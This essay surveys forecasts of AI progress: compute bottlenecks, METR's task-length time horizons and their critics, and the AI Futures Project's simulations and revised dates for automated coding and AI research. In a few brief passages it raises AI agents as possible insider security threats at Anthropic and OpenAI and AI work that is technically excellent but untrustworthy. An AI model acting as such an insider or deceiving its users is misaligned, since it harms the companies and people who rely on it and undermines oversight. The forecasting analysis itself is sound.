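Analysts disagree about what will hold back growth in computing power in the second half of the decade. The International Energy Agency blames the electricity grid, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as the power plants or data centres they serve. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, doesn't expect power to be a problem in the United States. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he says he thinks the main constraint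 by 2030 will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. Grid delays have been the bigger problem so far, as the construction record of 2026 shows, but developers can get around them by building gas plants next to data centres. They have no similar way around a shortage of chipmaking machines. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI, cited by Whitfill and colleagues, have argued that lengthening lead times will slow compute growth in any case.

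The agency's figures allow a rough estimate of how much growth in computing power will slow. The agency expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data centre capacity by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. The 93 large AI sites it tracks have 17 gigawatts today. If those sites held all existing AI capacity, adding 90 gigawatts would increase it about sixfold. Heffernan estimates that energy efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, which would roughly triple the computing per watt in four years. Together, the added capacity and better efficiency would increase AI computing power about 20-fold by the end of 2030, or 2.1-fold a year. Growth would be slower than this because AI chips at other sites make the starting point higher, though newer chips could improve faster than the old trend.

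That would be slower than 2.6-fold, but far from a halt. Forecasts of hardware limits have also been too cautious before. In January 2025, RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* estimated that training could demand up to 1 gigawatt at a single location by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026.

### One hardware schedule, many dates

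A forecaster who knew exactly how much hardware companies would have each year would still need to know how fast algorithms will improve. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that compute had contributed more than algorithms to earlier progress, but they warned that their benchmark data were noisy. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training about 3.5 times as efficient every year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 37 times.

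Small experiments give a lower figure. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period and better model designs 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year. But they used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per model, and *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some improvements help only at large scale. A technique that saves a tenth of the compute in a small experiment might save most of it in a large run. Small tests can therefore understate progress, and some algorithmic progress depends on having bigger computers, which supports Whitfill's link between the two.

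The next table shows how much these differences matter if a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, roughly the gap between a 100-day gigawatt run and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The faster hardware rate, 3.3-fold a year, is the recent growth in the largest single site. The slower rate is the estimate from the energy agency's figures.

| Hardware growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Years to the milestone |
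|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | None | 7.7 |
| 3.3-fold | 2-fold | 4.9 |
| 3.3-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.8 |
| 3.3-fold | 3.5-fold at first, with the pace doubling every year as AI helps | 2.2 |
| 3.3-fold | 37-fold | 1.9 |
| 2.1-fold | 3.5-fold, unaffected by the hardware slowdown | 4.6 |
| 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold, slowed in proportion to hardware | 6.1 |

With the faster hardware schedule, Whitfill and colleagues' range for algorithms puts the milestone between late 2028 and late 2031. If AI speeds up the research, their central estimate moves from autumn 2030 to early 2029, even with the same number of chips.

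The last two rows show why it matters whether experiments or researchers limit progress. If researchers, human or AI, can keep improving algorithms at the old pace with fewer new chips, the hardware slowdown delays progress by about ten months. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress slows along with compute, the delay is more than two years.

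## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasters can also extrapolate from what AI can already do instead of from compute. Most who do this use METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks an AI can complete. An exam score can't exceed 100%, but a time horizon can in principle keep rising for as long as AI improves, because someone can always set a longer task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

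METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses task length as its measure because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step. The first set had 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours. They came from three collections: SWAA (short pieces of software work), HCAST (software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (research problems in machine learning). Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

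METR measures a task's length by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can, then averaging the times of those who succeed. Because these people are new to the problem, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

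An AI agent then tries each task about six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. On tasks of roughly two hours, about the length of its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

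The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first measurement of the model, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 7 minutes at 90% and 7 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

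### A trend that has quickened

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models (the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes half the time) had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

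METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates using 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, or just over six months. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Since 2024 it was 89 days. Part of the change came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the scores of GPT-4 models by 35% to 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper.

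| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable |
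| GPT-6 Astra | Late summer 2026 | About a work week | New tasks, with human times mostly estimated |

The first four rows come from the January revision. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which changed its measurements again.

The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the models could not do. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the set as nearly saturated. When Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy the estimate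 was.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

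These results allow a rough test of the 2025 forecasts. GPT-6 Astra came out about sixteen months after o3. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, the horizon would have reached about 9 hours by then if it doubled every seven months, and about 30 hours if it doubled every four. The faster trend, which METR had mentioned only as a possibility, came much closer to the 40 hours of a work week, though the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

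Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR first estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons passed eight hours about six months later, with Opus 4.6.

### From a doubling time to a date

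If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for any longer horizon is easy to calculate:

months to target = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target / present horizon)

Going from 40-hour tasks to tasks that take a 2,000-hour work-year is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 20 months.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait from 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Wait from 40 hours, doubling every 7 months |
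|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 5.6 | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 9.0 | 2.7 years | 5.2 years |

A forecaster who distrusts the newest figure can start from 16 hours, the most that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. That adds 1.3 doublings, or five to nine months, to the forecast. Even a large error in the present horizon has a limited effect, because the formula takes its logarithm. The two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 and 66 hours, are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 13 months at the fast rate and 26 at the slow one. The choice of target matters more, since moving it from a work-month to ten work-years adds about two years at the fast rate and four at the slow one.

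The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. In early 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* suggested a median of three years to AGI based on the current rate, but predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' compute and could no longer grow so fast. Ten times a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure showed no slowdown yet, though slower growth in compute could still cause one. Other forecasters fit curves that rise faster than an exponential because they expect each doubling to be easier than the last.

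Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes, somewhat less impressive. It matters less for progress since then, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length above half an hour. Whether this continues for tasks of months or years is unknown.

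### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Critics object to METR's sample of human workers as well as its tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample exceedingly small and biased. If those workers were unusually slow or fast, the time horizons are wrong, but the doubling time may still be right. For example, doubling every human completion time would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

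*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between workers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to better workers. If so, long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's recorded times suggest, and the true trend would be steeper than METR's.

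The reliability objection is harder to answer. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart gives no information about 95% or 99%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher levels. That answers a doubt about the trend, but an employer who needs 99% reliability still can't give a week-long task to a model that completes such tasks half the time.

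Witkin also complains that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR has long accepted much of this criticism. The tasks involve no other people, few limit the resources an agent can use, and mistakes seldom have lasting costs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. The trends were similarly exponential but the horizons differed, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The recent speed-up may not be general either. Epoch AI notes that it found acceleration mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check answers.

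The best evidence on ordinary work comes from inside the companies. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting curves like METR's to those figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, going from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data.

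Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used more of the companies' data and found 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, and Naam believes the gap is widening. Some of the gap exists because METR measures task length by how long newcomers to a project take, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. The METR-based estimates are also extrapolations, because Naam converted scores on a capabilities index into time horizons.

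OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones. They are still useful, and the median researcher's daily use of them rose from more than $600 worth in mid-August to $2,400 worth by October. If the formula starts from OpenAI's two hours and doubles every five months, agents would reach tasks that take a work-month in about two and a half years and a work-year in about four. Those dates are later than the ones from METR's tasks, but still soon.

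### The missing finish line

Nobody has shown that any particular time horizon corresponds to AGI or to automated AI research. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon, a full working day, wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. Most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge built up over months, and a program can't score their results.

The same chart can give very different dates for when AI could do AI research, depending on what that research requires. A long project need not be a long task. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at once. If AI research mostly breaks down into pieces that take a week or less, today's horizon may be nearly long enough. But if it depends on someone learning over several years which problems are worth solving, an AI might need a horizon of ten work-years, or might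 reach that horizon on software tasks and still be unable to pick good problems.

METR's November tests included some work of the second kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR called Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR had too few tasks like these to show how fast models are improving at them.

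The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier METR experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had been competing since 2024. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real gains. The best two models did the equivalent of 16 to 24 hours of a volunteer's work, or two to three working days, on a program that people had already made more than twenty times as fast. This is a single problem, and METR has since seen stronger models, but it is closer to research than most of the tasks used to measure the time horizon.

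Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but a small rise might reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. METR's hours are equal units of human time, but Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that they aren't equal units of AI ability. Someone extending the trend can therefore estimate when the horizon should reach 2,000 hours, but not how much closer to AGI that will be.

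ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly AI scores on a benchmark can rise. It puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the AI must work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

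In March, scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 could be cited as evidence that AGI was many years away, but eight months later they no longer could. ARC-AGI-3 was not the last obstacle, either. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant at very hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. Models may meet that standard within months too, but nobody knows how many other tests they would still fail.

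## Simulations of automated AI research and their revised dates

Anyone who extends METR's time horizon in a straight line assumes that researchers will keep improving AI at the recent pace. If AI takes over part of the research, the pace will change, and estimating by how much requires a simulation. The best-known simulations come from the AI Futures Project, which has moved its dates later and earlier since April 2025 and has found serious mistakes in its first model.

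### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a story with numerical forecasts attached. Scott Alexander, one of its writers, summarised the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes human level around mid-year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* that November, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and their medians were somewhat later.

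*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, which tends to produce early dates. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of taking two months and a 30% chance of taking ten. A writer who always picks the likelier option gets a 20-month story, but the chance that all ten steps go quickly is under 3%. The most likely total is 44 months, with three slow steps. The details of a scenario are also individually unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the group had assigned a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in its story adopt.

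The numerical model forecast when AI would reach a milestone called the Superhuman Coder, an AI that could by itself match a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. This is somewhat harder to reach than Automated Coder, a milestone the group adopted later. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length required for a Superhuman Coder, allowing for AI speeding up research along the way. With every setting at its median, this method gave September 2028 if the horizon grew exponentially and January 2027 if it grew faster than exponentially.

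In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique, aimed above all at the faster curve. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.4 and the third 4.86, and the endless series adds up to a finite total:

6 months / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after five years, no matter how short it was at the start. The table compares two starting points under this curve and under ordinary exponential growth.

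| Horizon today | Doublings to a work-year (2,000 hours) | Time if every doubling takes 6 months | Time if each takes 10% less | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.0 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years | After 5 years |
| 1 second | 22.8 | 11.4 years | 4.5 years | After 5 years |

An AI with a one-second horizon is far less capable than one with a one-hour horizon. Under exponential growth, it would reach a work-year horizon almost six years later than the one-hour AI, but on the faster curve it would get there only about one year later. A forecaster who chooses the faster curve and a short first doubling time will therefore get an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. titotal thought there was far too little evidence for choosing this curve.

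The authors have kept a faster-than-exponential curve. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the measured horizon must become infinite at some point. An infinite horizon means only that making a task longer no longer makes the AI more likely to fail, not that the AI is infinitely intelligent. But the argument doesn't show that the curve has already started to bend, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the date depends on both. Kokotajlo found in December 2025 that switching the group's next model to a plain exponential moved his date for Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the date was 2030.

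### Coding, research taste and feedback

The AI Futures Project replaced its first model in December 2025. The new one starts with forecasts of a leading company's compute and human staff. At each time step, it calculates how much coding the people and AIs can do together, how many experiments the company can run, and how well the company chooses them. It uses these to work out how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the AIs more capable, so they do a larger share of the research in the next step.

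Coding is automated first. The original version used METR's trend to estimate the effective compute needed for Automated Coder. Once coding is fully automated, a company can set up experiments much faster, but it has a limited number of chips to run them on, so further gains in coding speed help less and less.

After that, progress depends mainly on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI that can do all the coding and matches the best human researcher's taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher. The model's estimates of how quickly taste improves are based on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. The group describes its translation from research skill to general ability, which gives the dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, as very rough.

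In the model behind *AI 2027*, once AI does all the research, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, which implies runaway growth. If the first doubling took six months, all the later ones together would take only 14 more. In the new model's median case, with improvements in research taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so after the same six-month start, the fifth would take just over a year. Better taste alone therefore no longer produces runaway growth, though more chips and better coding can still speed up research.

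No one knows the true values of most of these settings, so the group runs the simulation thousands of times, each time drawing values from ranges the forecaster considers plausible. Some of the ranges come from data, and the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses". It then counts how many runs reach a milestone by each date. With Lifland's ranges, successive doublings got faster in 38% of the December runs, and 17% of the runs were at least as explosive as the old model.

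With median settings, the old model predicted the Superhuman Coder for January 2027, and the new one predicted it for December 2031. About two of the five added years come from a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research before the milestone. Three other changes add about a year each: new parameter estimates, slower expected growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments, which the old model left out.

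The revised model assumes less help from early AI, which corrects two errors. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In practice the easier ideas run out, and the authors admitted they hadn't noticed this assumption. The old model also overestimated how much early AI would speed up research. If a Superhuman Coder would make research four times as fast, the old rule implied that AI halfway there, measured in powers of ten of effective compute, would already make it twice as fast. Part of this overestimate came from a bug in the code.

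Forecasters also adjust the simulation's results. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for Automated Coder in December, but he published mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The previous year's experience justified this kind of adjustment. The old model had given December 2028 for the Superhuman Coder, but he had published 2030 on a hunch, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to right.

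### The revisions

| Published | Milestone | Forecaster | Median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | Lifland | 2030 | First model, with dates moved later by judgement |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Mid-2032 | New model, with less early help from AI |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
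| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Faster growth, and a lower estimate of the horizon needed |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | January 2030 | Estimates from uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | Estimates from uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Halstead | January 2029 | First published forecast |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | Same model as for Automated Coder |
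| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors | During 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed |

Lifland's first two rows understate how much his view changed, because the later date is for an easier milestone. The group says improvements to its model accounted for more of that change than new evidence did. So the December revision is mostly evidence that the April model was wrong, not that AI progress slowed in 2025.

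By contrast, the April 2026 revision responded to events. METR had published its faster trend, and coding agents had become much more useful and popular. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting, in public and in private, that automated research would come even sooner. But part of Kokotajlo's change came from rethinking what an Automated Coder would need to do. He had thought it would need to succeed at 80% of three-year tasks, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 at work, he lowered that to one-year tasks.

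The August medians were only 26 months apart, but the uncertainty around them varied much more. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three used the same simulation and largely the same evidence, and they agree fairly well on how soon automated coding could arrive, but much less on how late.

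### The uplift model

Kokotajlo's change of threshold illustrates the main weakness of using time horizons. In December he had wondered whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or one of 100 years. Going from one to the other takes ten doublings, or more than three years at four months per doubling. In August Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. The other, which they prefer, uses uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers code with AI than without it.

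The uplift method has a simple version. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all, so the model subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

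The doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain itself (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. The last survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration grew. Always reporting double the true gain, for example, would leave it unchanged. Kokotajlo used five months partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought growth was slower than the surveys implied.

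The next table keeps the target at 20 and varies the other two numbers within the range of evidence that Kokotajlo considered.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Date if the gain doubles every 5 months | Date if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lowest estimate in an experiment by METR, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | August 2028 | January 2028 |
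| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | Average in Anthropic's April 2026 survey | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The first row is the least plausible. METR believed its experiment understated the benefit of AI, because people who expected a lot of help from it were less willing to take part. Without that row, the dates run from May 2027 to August 2028, so uncertainty about the two inputs changes the date by little more than a year. Changing the target has a smaller effect. In the full simulation, uplift is typically 32 when Automated Coder arrives, and using that as the target instead of 20 adds three and a half months to Kokotajlo's central estimate.

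All of these dates depend on the exponential continuing for several more doublings, which might not happen if AI stays weak at some essential part of the job. Halstead thought that the honesty and judgement of AI systems could become the bottleneck, so that engineers would spend their time checking work that was technically excellent but untrustworthy. The authors think the gain will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because the last tasks still done by people delay everything else, and automating them removes that delay.

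### AI 2027 against events

If events are following the scenario at a steady fraction of its speed, a forecaster can also stretch its remaining dates accordingly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

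By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. At 75%, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the group had dropped some predictions whose dates had passed from the August comparison, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, so the rise doesn't simply mean that AI progress had sped up. The February result also depended on the method of averaging. Counting each prediction separately, instead of averaging within categories first, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

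The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well. Revenue at the leading AI companies was at first somewhat below the prediction but later exceeded it.

The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. It predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the leading American ones, which was roughly right, since the group measured a gap of about four months in August. But it also predicted that China would merge its AI projects and prioritize acquiring chips, and the group could find no sign of this. It described American companies as secure against professional criminals and their own insiders, but Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that standard if their own AI agents count as insiders. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI. The survey the group had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although the group thinks AI has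 plainly become more prominent and the survey may be a poor measure.

The most important shortfall was in the speedup of AI research, which drives everything else in the scenario. Early in the year, the group estimated that the speedup was only 17% of what the scenario called for at that point. Part of the gap arose because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. A scenario can still be close to right about revenue, benchmarks and data centres when the feedback it depends on has barely started. Readers could therefore infer little from an overall pace of 65% or 75% about whether an explosion of AI research was on its way.

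### The November surprise

Three months later the speedup seemed to be ahead of schedule. METR had investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given so large an effect less than a 4% chance.

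A 1.7-fold speedup of progress is a much larger gain than staff working 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on experiments, which need chips. Other forecasters were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

On 10 November the authors all moved their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They combined several methods. In August Kokotajlo had forecast the end of 2028, so his date moved one to two years earlier.

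| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
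| Toy model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain the feedback | Sometime in 2027 |
| August simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. It keeps only the runs of the August simulation that match METR's estimate, then looks at when those runs reach the milestone. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, more than 96% of runs fail this test. Discarding them is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound and its settings were merely too cautious. But such a poor prediction is also a reason to think the model's structure is wrong, in which case the surviving runs may match November by accident and be wrong after that. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 moves the date later, because that implies slower growth than the surviving runs typically show.

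The simplest method avoids this problem by assuming that progress continues at its recent rate, and it still gives 2027. Someone who doubts that AI's help with research will keep growing can therefore arrive at the authors' date if they accept that the recent rate is real and will last.

The authors looked for what had gone wrong in both the simulation's settings and its structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding when AI is close to the Automated Coder level. The surviving runs also suggest that research taste improved sooner than expected. In the median surviving run, AI's taste already matched that of a typical researcher at the company in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, had hinted at this. In those results, Claude Opus 5 matched human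 experts at judging research, at least on questions with checkable answers.

Halstead had also warned that the simulation's figures for compute and staff dated from December 2025 and left out the rumoured pretraining backlog, which could have sped up progress in 2026 without AI doing the work. The backlog can't account for METR's finding if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, but the two causes are hard to separate. METR estimates the total acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven speedup is only about 1.2, and there would be much less acceleration for the August simulation to account for.

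Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a serious possibility. He also thinks much of the November revision was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. If he is right, the jump came partly from how the forecasters weighed company statements, and updating more steadily on the evidence would have moved their dates earlier in smaller steps.

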